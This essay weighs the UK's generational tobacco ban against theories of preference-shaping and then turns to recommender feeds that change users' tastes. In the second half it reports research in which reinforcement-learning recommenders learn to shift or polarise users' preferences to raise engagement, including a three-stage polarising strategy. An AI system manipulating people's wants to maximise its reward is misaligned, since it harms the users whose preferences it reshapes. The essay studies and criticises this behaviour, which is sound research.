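The law will prevent some people from wanting cigarettes and override the preferences of others. If people born from 2009 onwards smoked at the 2025 rate for young adults, about 72 in every 1,000 would smoke. Nobody knows how many of those 72 will fall into each group, but suppose for illustration that the law keeps 50 from ever wanting cigarettes and the other 22 come to want them anyway.

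| People in every 1,000 | Without the law | With the law | Effect on their preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 928 | Do not smoke | Do not smoke | None, though they lose an option |
| 50 | Come to want cigarettes | Never want them | Prevented |
| 22 | Come to want cigarettes | Want them, but no shop may sell to them | Overridden |

The 22 would probably include many who had started smoking before they were 18. A seventeen-year-old smoker born in 2009 could have expected to buy cigarettes legally from shops at eighteen, but now shops will never be allowed to sell to them. Like the user whose assistant placed a bet in play money, these smokers may or may not get what they wanted from a substitute. Some may be content with a vape, if they wanted nicotine rather than a cigarette.

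It is less clear what the 50 have missed. Cigarettes would have been easy to get, so on the proactive view they have lost the benefit of a desire they could have satisfied every day. But Heathwood's proposal counts a desire only if its object genuinely appeals to the person, and many smokers describe something closer to Parfit's drug. Sue Mountain, who started at eleven and later had cancer of the larynx, says in the government's announcement that "it's not that you love smoking, but you need it". Smokers also tend to develop a desire to quit, which often goes unsatisfied. In 2025, 35% of smokers tried to stop and 29% of those attempts succeeded, according to Drink and Drugs News' *More than a million people quit smoking last year* (2026), so about a quarter of all smokers tried and failed that year. Even someone who thinks new satisfied desires are good for people should subtract these frustrations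 from the benefit.

### Whether the law serves people's own ends

Many liberals think a government should be neutral about what makes a life good, so it shouldn't decide, for example, that a long life is better than a shorter one with cigarettes. These liberals can usually accept means paternalism, which serves people's existing ends, but not ends paternalism. Kniess (2024), in *Shaping people's preferences*, considers four ways to reconcile strict tobacco policies with this neutrality and finds that none fully succeeds.

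One is to say that the policies aren't paternalistic, because smoking harms other people. Kniess replies that a government can limit second-hand smoke by banning smoking in public places, just as it can ban drink-driving without discouraging drinking. The cost to taxpayers is disputed, since smokers who die early draw less in pensions and healthcare, and insurers could charge smokers more to cover any remaining cost. A government that tried to eliminate every preference that burdens others to some degree would also have to discourage many noisy hobbies. The official figures partly support these doubts. Of the £33.4 billion of benefits forecast in the impact assessment over thirty years, £27.3 billion comes from higher productivity. That category includes lost earnings and early death, so much of the loss falls on smokers themselves.

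The government relies more heavily on smokers' wish to quit. In the impact assessment, officials describe the difficulty of quitting as a gap between what smokers would prefer to do and what they can do, which is the language of means paternalism. But a smoker can want to quit and also want the government not to ban cigarettes. Kniess adds that smokers may give survey answers that sound respectable, and that taxes and stigma may have produced some of their regret. If so, a government that cites this regret is appealing to preferences it helped to create.

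These are good reasons not to infer that smokers want someone to stop them. But the surveys also show that most smokers wish they had never started. That is more relevant to a generational ban, because it is better evidence for preventing the preference than for overriding it. The evidence is imperfect, because a survey of current smokers leaves out anyone who smoked happily for a few years and then quit.

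Other writers appeal to what smokers would want if they were fully informed and rational. Kniess compares this argument to John Stuart Mill's example of a traveller about to step onto a broken bridge. It is fine to hold the traveller back because they don't want to fall into the river, and they will say so once they hear about the bridge. But a committed smoker who hears about the risks may still want a cigarette, and may not recognise the preferences of this idealised self as their own. People also choose careers and partners without being fully informed or rational, and few would want the government to correct those choices.

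The remaining argument appeals to people's later approval. Most former smokers are glad that they stopped, but it isn't clear that they would be as glad if someone else had made them stop. Kniess also points out that a government could push people into an official religion and then cite the converts' satisfaction. Happy Parent raised the same problem for the "as judged by themselves" test. This argument is even weaker for a generational ban, because someone who has never wanted a cigarette has no change of mind to approve of.

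Kniess thinks it is more honest to admit that these policies try to change what people want. He notes that campaigners call for a world without tobacco by 2040, not for "informed, rational and voluntary tobacco use". The UK government's aim of 0% smoking fits his view, since informing smokers better would not be enough to achieve it.

### Kniess's case for shaping preferences

Kniess argues that a government can shape preferences and still be neutral. He first observes that laws always affect what people want. People tend to like what they know and to value what they already have, and the law influences what they know and have. It also affects what seems normal. Where governments legalised same-sex marriage, for example, homophobic attitudes declined, partly because of the change in the law.

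A government that leaves people's preferences to families and markets is also choosing how those preferences form, and it has to justify that choice. With tobacco, it would be giving much of the influence over those preferences to the industry, which has marketed smoking to boys as daring and to girls as empowering.

Kniess decides which preferences to discourage by appealing to generic goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life, such as health, wealth and liberty. The idea comes from Rawls's primary goods and Sen's capabilities. A government may discourage a preference that seriously threatens these goods without taking a view on which lives are best. Kniess's examples are footbinding and the use of arsenic as a skin treatment. Governments discouraged these practices for the sake of the people who engaged in them and of those who would otherwise have come to want them.

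Kniess then considers how strong a complaint each group could make. Non-smokers lose an option that few of them would use. In a New Zealand study he cites, 3.1% of people aged 20 to 24 took up smoking, as did 1.4% of those aged 25 to 34. Future people lose an option they aren't attached to, and gain health and money. They have no settled goals yet, so the policy doesn't imply a judgement about any. Current smokers have the most serious complaints, because quitting is painful and smoking may be part of their friendships or their sense of who they are. A generational ban weakens these complaints because current smokers can still buy tobacco. He concludes that if such policies are justified, it is mainly because of the interests of future people.

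### How much the unavoidability of influence proves

Governments seem unable to avoid influencing preferences, but they can avoid trying to eliminate a particular one. Kniess accepts that a government must be neutral in its aims and justifications, even though it can't be neutral in its effects. His argument therefore means that a government can't justify inaction by claiming to leave people's preferences alone, but it doesn't give a reason to choose a ban over some other policy.

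The UK already bans tobacco advertising and sponsorship, requires plain packaging and restricts displays in shops, so teenagers there grow up with much less of the marketing that Kniess describes. The tobacco industry's power was a good reason for those measures, but it is a weaker reason for banning sales as well. Keeping plain packets behind the counter would also shape preferences, while leaving anyone over 18 free to buy them.

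The case for the ban depends mostly on generic goods, such as health, that nearly everybody values. But people disagree about how much health to give up for other things. A smoker who would rather have thirty years of cigarettes than ten more years of life doesn't deny that health is useful. Kniess acknowledges that there may be no single right balance, and recommends democratic consultation in hard cases. In the government's consultation in late 2023, 63.2% of respondents supported the generational ban and 32.2% opposed it, according to the impact assessment. The oldest people it would cover were then fourteen. They will be able to vote for repeal as adults, though the better the law works, the fewer of them will have a reason to. Ministers plan to review the policy in January 2032, when the oldest will have just turned 23.

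Kniess also emphasises that future people greatly outnumber present ones. This helps his argument less in the UK than it might elsewhere, because the government expects smoking to fall to 4.9% even without the law, and the law can improve the health only of people who would otherwise have smoked. In a country the size of England, that is still roughly two million people, so the argument holds, but it is weaker than present smoking rates would suggest.

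### Withdrawing an option and withholding one

In *Withdrawing Versus Withholding Freedoms* (2016), Andreas Schmidt argues that taking away an option people have often restricts their freedom more than withholding a similar one they lack. For tobacco, however, Schmidt thinks this difference is at best a very weak reason to favour the status quo. Many people think that if someone invented cigarettes today, governments would and should keep them off the market. On Schmidt's view, anyone who believes this also has reason to support abolishing cigarettes now, if necessary by banning their sale.

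Withdrawing and withholding concern people's options, whereas overriding and preventing concern their preferences. The two distinctions can come apart.

| | Wants to smoke | Has never wanted to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes withheld (UK law) | A seventeen-year-old smoker born in 2009 | A classmate of the same age |
| Cigarettes withdrawn (total ban) | A fifty-year-old smoker | A fifty-year-old non-smoker |

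The UK law overrides the preference of a seventeen-year-old who already smokes, but it doesn't take away anything they could legally buy. A total ban would take away a fifty-year-old non-smoker's legal option to buy tobacco, but it wouldn't override their preference, because they don't want to smoke.

Bovens (2016), in *Don't Mess with My Smokes*, largely agrees with Schmidt but thinks freedom gives somewhat more reason for caution. He defends what he calls the nonequivalence thesis for some products, which holds that a good reason to keep a product off the market isn't always a good reason to remove it once it is there. His main example is the English pub. A country without pubs might sensibly refuse to introduce them, but closing England's pubs would destroy a way of life that people value.

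Smokers can say something similar. Bovens mentions writers who work late into the night over cigarettes, and friends who enjoy smoking together. One former smoker compared quitting to taking a pill that supplies all the nutrition a person needs. Someone who took it would never be hungry, but would miss meals with the people they love.

Still, Bovens thinks the case for keeping cigarettes is weaker than the case for keeping pubs. Many people drink so little that losing the pub would barely improve their health, but very few smoke so little that it does them no harm. People who have quit smoking also tend to think it was worth it, whereas villagers who lose their pub go on missing it. Bovens uses later approval to estimate how much people have lost, which is more modest than using it to justify the interference. But this estimate may be too low, because former smokers may have stopped caring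 about what they used to enjoy.

Bovens worries most about how, and how quickly, governments withdraw cigarettes. Smoking is most common among people with less money, and a tobacco tax leaves them poorer if they don't quit. Psychiatric patients may avoid treatment if a hospital forces them to stop smoking at a very difficult time in their lives. He concludes that a policy can still be arbitrary even if there are good health reasons for it, and that governments should also consult the people affected.

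The UK law avoids much of this by letting existing smokers keep buying tobacco. But the people it bars from buying cigarettes will grow up among smokers, not in a world where cigarettes were never invented. In 2023, 20.2% of people in routine and manual jobs smoked, compared with 7.9% in managerial and professional ones. An apprentice born in 2009 may join a workplace where the older staff go outside together to smoke. The apprentice never had the option of buying cigarettes but could still miss out on the company, as a smoker might if cigarettes were taken away.

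### A ban for everyone

Kalle Grill and Kristin Voigt go further and argue in a 2016 paper that a complete ban on selling cigarettes would be justified if it were effective. They accept that it would restrict freedom, fail to respect some people's autonomous choices, and leave some individuals worse off. They think the gains in well-being and equality would outweigh these drawbacks, because lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average and the harm falls disproportionately on disadvantaged people.

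A complete ban would differ from the UK law, at least at first, mainly by overriding existing preferences, because it would stop shops from selling to the 4.9 million people who already smoke. These people are in the most immediate danger, and the generational ban does little for them directly, so anyone who cares only about well-being should see their exemption as a serious drawback. There are practical reasons for the exemption, including the pain of withdrawal and the illegal market that millions of addicted customers could support. But it is easiest to defend if it matters in itself that these people already have the preference. Grill and Voigt can agree that this matters and still give more weight to ten years of life.

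### Different rules for people born a day apart

In the summer of 2050, a shop will be allowed to sell cigarettes to a 41-year-old born on 31 December 2008, but not to a 41-year-old born the next day. Kemi Badenoch, then a government minister, voted against an earlier version of the bill in April 2024, partly because it would permanently give people born a day apart different rights. Age limits are usually defended on the grounds that they treat everyone alike over a lifetime, since everyone is under 18 for the same number of years. That defence doesn't work for a birth-date rule, because the ban never ends for the people it covers.

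Supporters can reply that the younger group gets the better deal, since the law protects them from an addiction most smokers regret. But this won't persuade a 41-year-old who has thought about it and wants to smoke. A better reply is that older smokers formed their habits when they could legally buy tobacco, and that cutting them off would be harsh. New laws often make exceptions for people who relied on the old ones.

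However, a date of birth is only a rough guide to who has formed the habit. The law lets a man born in 2008 who has never smoked buy cigarettes, but not a woman born in 2009 who has smoked since she was thirteen. Letting only registered smokers buy cigarettes would match the reason for the exemption more closely, but smokers would have to put their names on a government list.

Equality is also no particular reason to let people smoke, since a total ban would treat all adults alike, just as having no ban would. If the unequal treatment is acceptable, that is because it spares existing smokers without implying that younger adults are less able to run their own lives. The government could make this easier to believe by explaining the exemption as a concession to people who are already addicted.

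### The libertarian objection

Libertarians would object even if the law treated everyone alike. They think adults may do as they like with their own bodies and trade with anyone willing, and that the state may not stop them for their own good. The Act punishes only sellers and go-betweens, but that makes little difference to libertarians, because a right to smoke isn't worth much if nobody may sell tobacco.

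ASH replies that smoking isn't a free choice, since two in three people who try a cigarette go on to smoke daily. Addiction makes choices less free but doesn't remove them altogether, and about one smoker in ten quit in 2025, according to figures for that year. The reply also doesn't apply to someone who decides at thirty, knowing the risks, to take up smoking. Libertarians can support strict rules for children and still insist that this person should be allowed to buy cigarettes.

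Few people start smoking at thirty, so the law interferes with very few mature decisions to start. For the same reason, a minimum age of 25 might prevent most of the same smoking while leaving older adults free to choose. Supporters of a lifelong ban therefore need a further argument, and the most promising one is that smoking runs in families. According to the impact assessment, young people whose parents smoke could be three or even four times as likely to smoke as those from non-smoking homes. If parents' smoking is a cause of this, adults who smoke help to create the preference in children too young to consent to it, and a minimum age of 25 would let each new generation of parents pass the habit on. The comparison doesn't prove that parents' smoking is the cause, though, because families also share income, neighbourhoods and genes.

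Libertarians also worry about what governments will restrict next. In the government's announcement, Greg Fell, president of the Association of Directors of Public Health, welcomes a shift "away from individual choice" and hopes for a change in how the country deals with gambling and alcohol. Libertarians can reasonably cite this as evidence that their worry is plausible. But Bovens's comparison with pubs shows how someone could support the tobacco law and oppose a similar one for alcohol, since the alcohol law would deprive many more people of something valuable with little benefit to their health.

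### Vaccines and the right to an open future

Unlike the tobacco law, which removes an option, a nicotine vaccine would leave the option open and change the person. It would prompt the body to make antibodies that bind to nicotine in the blood, so that little of it reaches the brain and smoking gives little pleasure. Researchers developed such vaccines mainly to help smokers quit. The best-known candidate, NicVAX, did no better than a placebo in two large trials reported in 2011. But suppose that one worked for life, and that parents or the state could give it to ten-year-olds.

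A vaccinated girl could still buy and smoke cigarettes as an adult if the law allowed it, but she would seem to have lost some freedom. Freedom therefore seems to depend on more than which options are open. Similarly, a drug that left a child unable to enjoy music would take something important from her, even if she could still go to concerts.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of a "right to an open future" helps explain why. In a 1980 essay, he argued that adults must hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them, and that others can violate these rights before then. For example, someone who cut off a baby's legs would violate its later right to walk down the street, even though it can't walk yet. A critic of the vaccine could argue that it similarly takes away a choice that belongs to the adult the child will become.

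But every upbringing closes off some possibilities, so the right can't require parents to preserve them all. It makes more sense to ask how much a possibility matters and what else it leads to. Kniess borrows Feinberg's idea of a "fecund" option, one that makes other choices possible, and thinks smoking is a poor example. Being able to enjoy music can lead to friendships, a career or a lifelong interest. Nicotine addiction more often uses up money and health that a person could have used for something else. By this measure, the vaccine would probably leave the girl's future more open overall.

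This answer requires a judgement about what is worth being able to enjoy, and parents or governments could make that judgement badly. A lifelong vaccine against the pleasure of alcohol would prevent some terrible addictions, but many people who would have enjoyed an occasional drink with friends would lose that pleasure. The vaccine is also harder to undo than the tobacco ban. If Parliament repealed the ban, an adult who had never smoked could try a cigarette and might enjoy it, but changing the law would not restore a vaccinated adult's ability to enjoy alcohol.

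A vaccine that wore off at around twenty would be much easier to justify. It would cover the years in which 83% of smokers now start, when parents already make many medical decisions for their children. The adult could then decide whether to renew it. They wouldn't know what they might enjoy about nicotine, but neither does anyone else who has never smoked.

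## Feeds that change what their users want

The tobacco law openly targets one want, and Parliament voted on it. Recommender feeds also influence which wants people form, but usually nobody has chosen those wants. A recommender is software that selects and orders the videos or posts each user sees. Companies generally train it to increase engagement, measured by clicks, likes, shares and viewing time.

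### How a recommender can gain by changing a taste

A recommender repeatedly predicts how likely a user is to click on each available item, shows the likeliest ones, and updates its predictions from the user's response. If watching something also affects what the user likes, their taste shifts a little each time, and later clicks depend on the new taste.

Suppose Maya clicks on 40% of the cookery videos in her feed and 10% of the celebrity gossip. If the feed showed her 1,000 cookery videos in a month, she would click on 400. Suppose it starts the month with 200 gossip videos instead. She clicks on only 20 of these, compared with 80 if they had been cookery, but she gets to know the people in them and afterwards clicks on 60% of the gossip she sees. If the remaining 800 videos are also gossip, she clicks on 480 of them, which brings the month's total to 500.

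A myopic recommender, which maximises the next click, would not start with gossip, because gossip gets fewer clicks at first. But some companies use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that maximises total reward over time. A recommender trained this way could learn to show gossip early if, across many users, more clicks tend to follow when it does. It could learn this without any concept of Maya's taste.

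Some tastes are easier to please than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest this may be because more content exists to satisfy them, or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. Even a myopic recommender could narrow Maya's tastes by repeating whatever she clicked on last, though it wouldn't choose the videos for that purpose.

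### Serving, creating and starving a taste

If Maya clicks on more gossip, the feed may have created a taste for it, or it may have started serving a taste she already had. The engagement data could look the same in both cases. CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* describes this problem for political videos, where one-sided viewing may come from the algorithm or from the viewer's own preferences.

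A feed can also suppress an interest by never showing anything related to it. Maya might love woodworking videos, but if none appear she can't click on them, and the lack of clicks looks like a lack of interest. If she already enjoys woodworking, the feed frustrates that preference, which may then fade. If she has never come across it, the feed may keep her from developing that preference.

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps suggests how starving a preference can sustain itself. For about a week in spring 2022, the app promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to bed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 users in the promotion group with 100,000 in a control group. The promotion ran only between 1 and 5 a.m., and it stopped for each user once one of the videos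 appeared in their feed.

The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the promotion group that week, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Only about 18% of the group received a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Among users who received one because of the promotion, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93%. They remark that the effects are unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

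Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have enjoyed. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little evidence that they liked it, so it kept showing them very little. One bedtime video could break this cycle. In the following weeks, the app recommended slightly more games, anime and celebrity videos to the promotion group, and fewer videos about books and current affairs.

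If this is right, users already had a taste that the feed had been neglecting, and the feed began to serve it. But the study measured only behaviour, and nobody had asked the users beforehand what they liked, so the celebrities may have created some of the taste. Users also went on to play a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, perhaps because the app was matching videos to them better, or because they had developed more of an appetite for videos in general. For users who wanted to be asleep by midnight, a feed that better suited their taste in videos made that harder.

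### Carroll's simulation

To find out whether a recommender has changed people's tastes, researchers need to know what those tastes were before. Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by simulating the users. They were among the first to show that training a recommender for long-run engagement can shift tastes, and they proposed a way to predict and limit the shift before the recommender is deployed.

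Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and so is the content of each item. Write $u$ for the taste and $x$ for the item, both as arrows of length 1. The engagement from an item is then

$$r = u \cdot x,$$

which is 1 if the item matches the taste exactly, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposites. Users choose from the selection on offer with some randomness, favouring items close to their taste. They also come to expect that future selections will look like the current one, and their tastes drift towards whatever would be more rewarding if so, rather as the fox's wants adapted to what it could reach.

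Users begin with tastes near 130° on the circle. They choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80° or, especially, 270°, which makes them easier to please. When the items are random, most tastes drift towards 80°. The recommender trained for long-run engagement instead pushes them towards 270°, nearly opposite where they began. The myopic recommender pushes them the same way, but less strongly.

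The researchers deliberately built this opportunity into the simulation. Their result therefore shows that a system will learn to exploit such an opportunity if one exists, but it doesn't show how often one exists in real feeds.

#### Forecasting the shift

A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen. Given a history, the network estimates the probability of each taste the user might currently have. An assumed rule about how people choose then turns these probabilities into a prediction of the user's next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices the users made.

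To test a new recommender, the researchers had it propose a selection, used the network to simulate the user's choice, added both to the history, and repeated the process. Running this many times gives a forecast of how tastes would change, before any real user is exposed to the new system. The forecast depends on the assumed rule for how users choose. It was still good when the researchers made that rule somewhat wrong, but got worse when they made it more wrong. Varied data also helps. Half of the simulated histories came from a recommender that picked at random from many kinds of selection, and few companies would want to try that on their customers.

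#### Penalising the shift

The penalty works by scoring each chosen item against two further tastes. One is the user's initial taste, $u_0$. The other is the taste the user would have had by that time if the feed had been random, $u_t^{\text{rand}}$, which is the paper's approximation of a no-influence baseline. With equal weights, the penalised recommender maximises the total over time of

$$x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rand}}.$$

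The table gives the scores when the researchers trained and judged the recommenders with a perfect model of the simulated users.

| Taste used for scoring | Myopic, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-run, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The taste the recommender induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The taste under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
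| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

A company that looked only at engagement (the first row) would choose the unpenalised long-run recommender. That recommender scores about zero when judged by users' initial tastes, meaning the disliked items cancel out the liked ones. The penalty raises this score to 6.21 but lowers engagement by about 30%.

In practice a company would have to use the learned network instead of a perfect model. When the researchers trained both long-run recommenders on the network's simulated users, the true totals were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, so the penalty still worked. But the network's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company relying on the network would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated how badly the unpenalised one was doing.

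#### What the penalty costs users

The penalty also discourages new tastes that users would welcome. Suppose a listener's taste would stay at 0° with a random feed, but the recommender could introduce them to jazz, at 90°, and they would come to love it. A perfect jazz recommendation would then score a total of 1, with 1 from the new taste and 0 from each of the other two. If the recommender left the listener's taste alone, a perfect recommendation would score 3. The recommender would therefore gain from introducing jazz only if it could serve the old taste less than a third as well as the new one.

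Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless shifts, and say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. On the proactive view, the listener loses the benefit of a new desire that the feed could easily have satisfied. Like the requirement that people approve of a nudge beforehand, the penalty favours whatever the person already wants. Comparing the listener with someone who has a random feed reduces this bias, because it allows for tastes that would have changed anyway. But a feed of random videos is itself a strong and peculiar influence, so it is a doubtful guide to how someone would have developed with no feed.

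### User tampering

A different approach is to look at why the recommender showed the item. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for manipulating users' opinions through recommendations to increase long-term engagement. They trace it to a causal path in which a recommendation changes the user's hidden interests, those interests affect later clicks, and the clicks bring reward.

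One definition of user tampering compares two versions of a recommender, one trained in the real world and the other given the same training in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect what users later prefer. The first version is exploiting user tampering if it would ever make a different recommendation from the second in the same situation.

On this definition, a feed is tampering if it plays jazz because jazz fans will be easier to please next year, but not if it plays jazz because the listener will probably enjoy it tonight, even if a lifelong taste results. This seems to explain what is objectionable about Maya's month of gossip better than how far her taste moved does. But the definition also covers a feed that starts with easy pieces so that the listener will come to enjoy harder ones, as a good music teacher does. So whether tampering is bad must also depend on something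 else, such as whether the listener wanted to learn.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simulation in which a recommender offers every user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%. This rule simplifies a finding that seeing a lot of opposing content can harden people's views.

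The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they did click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it showed them articles that matched their existing tastes.

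For comparison, the researchers tried a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It got about as many clicks. Polarising the users brought little or no extra engagement, yet the training arrived at that strategy every time they repeated it. This suggests that a company can't rule out tampering by pointing out that it would gain little from it.

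### What happens to real users

In earlier work on YouTube, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) concluded that what people watch has mostly reflected their own preferences since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. If a partisan viewer switches to moderate videos, the sidebar stops recommending partisan ones after about 30 videos. But the study used bots, which have no tastes to change, so it is better evidence of how recommendations adjust to viewing habits than of how people respond to them.

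In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested human viewers on an imitation of the site. More partisan recommendations did not detectably polarise their attitudes in the short term.

Three experiments on working social networks lasted longer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used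 a similar extension to test five alternative ways of choosing and ordering posts on three platforms.

The table gives some effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people typically differ from one another. Feelings towards political parties are on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
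| Platform | X, 2023 | X, 2024 | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 |
| Length | 7 weeks | 10 days, the last 7 with altered feeds | 6 months |
| People | 4,965 | 1,256 | 9,386 |
| Opinions or feelings | Views on policy and news 0.12 SD more conservative after switching to the algorithm; no significant change after switching away | 2.1 points warmer to the other party with fewer hostile posts; 2.5 points colder with more | Gap in warmth between own and other party 1.5 points smaller |
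| Behaviour | More engagement and more conservative accounts followed after switching to the algorithm | No significant change in engagement | About 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit, 19 more on X |
| Tastes | Not measured directly | Not measured | Not measured |

The effects are small, though Stray and colleagues compare theirs to about two and a half years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. They could alter feeds only on desktop computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing a whole platform might have a larger effect.

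Gauthier and colleagues report the result most relevant to prevention. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. People who had been using the algorithm and switched it off showed no comparable change in the other direction. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users started following them, so those accounts stayed in their feeds under either setting. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common than in the chronological feeds of those who had not.

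Deciding to follow someone is the closest thing to a new taste in any of these experiments. If the explanation is right, keeping the algorithm off can prevent a preference that turning it off later will not remove. However, users had chosen their own initial setting, and only about a quarter were on the chronological feed. People who deliberately avoid an algorithm may react to one differently from everyone else, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

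There is fairly good evidence that feeds can move opinions and feelings a little, but much less evidence on whether they create tastes. To find out, researchers could give people different feeds for several months, then offer them all the same varied selection and see what they chose. None of the three studies did this, and none tested whether a platform's recommender had learned to change its users to increase later engagement.

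### Habit and self-control

A feed can also change how much people want to use it. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The researchers paid some users to spend less time on social media and a few other apps for three weeks. Those users cut their use by 39% and kept using the apps less after the payments stopped. This suggests that social media is habit-forming, meaning that using it now makes people want to use it more later.

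Other participants received a tool for limiting their own future screen time. Their use fell by 16%, even though nobody paid them to set strict limits. People who simply liked social media would have had no reason to restrict themselves, so the economists infer that many have a problem with self-control. They estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

Habit formation means a feed helps create the want it later satisfies. A self-control problem means satisfying an immediate want can frustrate a longer-standing one, as when someone intends to read before bed but scrolls until 2 a.m. In both cases, a company is wrong to count minutes of use as satisfied preferences.

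In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election reported feeling slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, as did those who left Instagram, by 0.04. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found a significant effect on well-being from changing the feeds of people who kept using the platform.

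Habit might also explain some of the extra hours on the Chinese video app. A week of staying up late could have made users more likely to keep doing it, even if the recommender had learned nothing. The lasting change in which videos the app recommended is good evidence, though, that the recommender did learn something.

### Two remedies

A platform that dislikes the effect of its feed can change what it introduces people to or withhold what they already ask for. Suppose it is worried about political commentators who make their followers angry. It could stop recommending these commentators to people who don't follow them, which would prevent some users from developing a taste for them. Or it could hide the commentators' posts from their followers, which would override a preference those followers have already acted on.

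If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, changing the recommendations would mostly help newcomers, because people who already follow the commentators would keep receiving their posts. The platform would then face a choice much like the one between a generational tobacco ban and a total ban.

The experiment by Stray and colleagues gives a rough idea of how each approach affects users' experience. One of their five systems only reordered posts, moving constructive ones up and insulting or outraged ones down. It reduced their measure of political hostility by 0.042 SD, without a significant decline in how people rated their experience. Another inserted news articles, up to 15% of the feed, and reduced hostility by a similar amount, 0.044 SD, but people's ratings of their experience fell by 0.068 SD. Ratings fell almost as much under a system that replaced political posts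 with ones that contradict party stereotypes.

The researchers suggest that the systems with lower ratings may have removed posts people valued. That would fit the idea that people mind losing posts they asked for more than having them reordered. But the systems also differed in what they added, and unwelcome news alone could have lowered the ratings. Reordering can also have the same effect as removing a post if it moves so far down that nobody reaches it.

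People may mind a change less because they don't notice it. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group. Yet across the whole experiment, about three-quarters of participants said the browser extension had not affected their experience of X. Unlike a platform's ordinary users, they had agreed to take part in research. Like the user whose assistant hid the betting odds, someone who never hears of a commentator doesn't know there is anything to object to. A platform that chooses prevention therefore has more reason to announce it.

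It also matters who decides what the feed should encourage. Many people want less hostility between parties, but the same tools could promote one party. Piccardi and colleagues in effect showed that the tools work in both directions, since their experiment also made some participants colder towards their opponents.

The screen-time limits in *Digital Addiction* avoid most of these problems because users chose the limits themselves. If Maya asks for no gossip after eleven at night, the feed will withhold something she wants at midnight, but it will be following her own earlier preference, which she can withdraw in the morning. She could also ask the feed to stop offering her new kinds of gossip. Neither request requires the company to judge which of her tastes are good for her. Such requests don't help people who are content with a taste the feed gave them, and they depend on the company honouring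 them even though they reduce engagement.

### What EU law covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The main ban has several conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
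- It thereby causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

An AI system that deceived people into a ruinous investment could meet these conditions. Maya's feed almost certainly would not, because it never deceives her, no single decision she makes goes wrong, and an enthusiasm for gossip hardly counts as significant harm. Tampering that turned moderate users into extremists might be harmful enough, but a regulator would still have to identify the decisions it caused. The words "aim or effect" cover distortions nobody intended, but "purposefully" leaves some doubt about whether the conditions cover a technique that a recommender found by trial and error.

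A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It doesn't require the system to cause a particular decision, so it could more easily apply to a feed that gradually drew children into gambling. The system must still materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to cause it.

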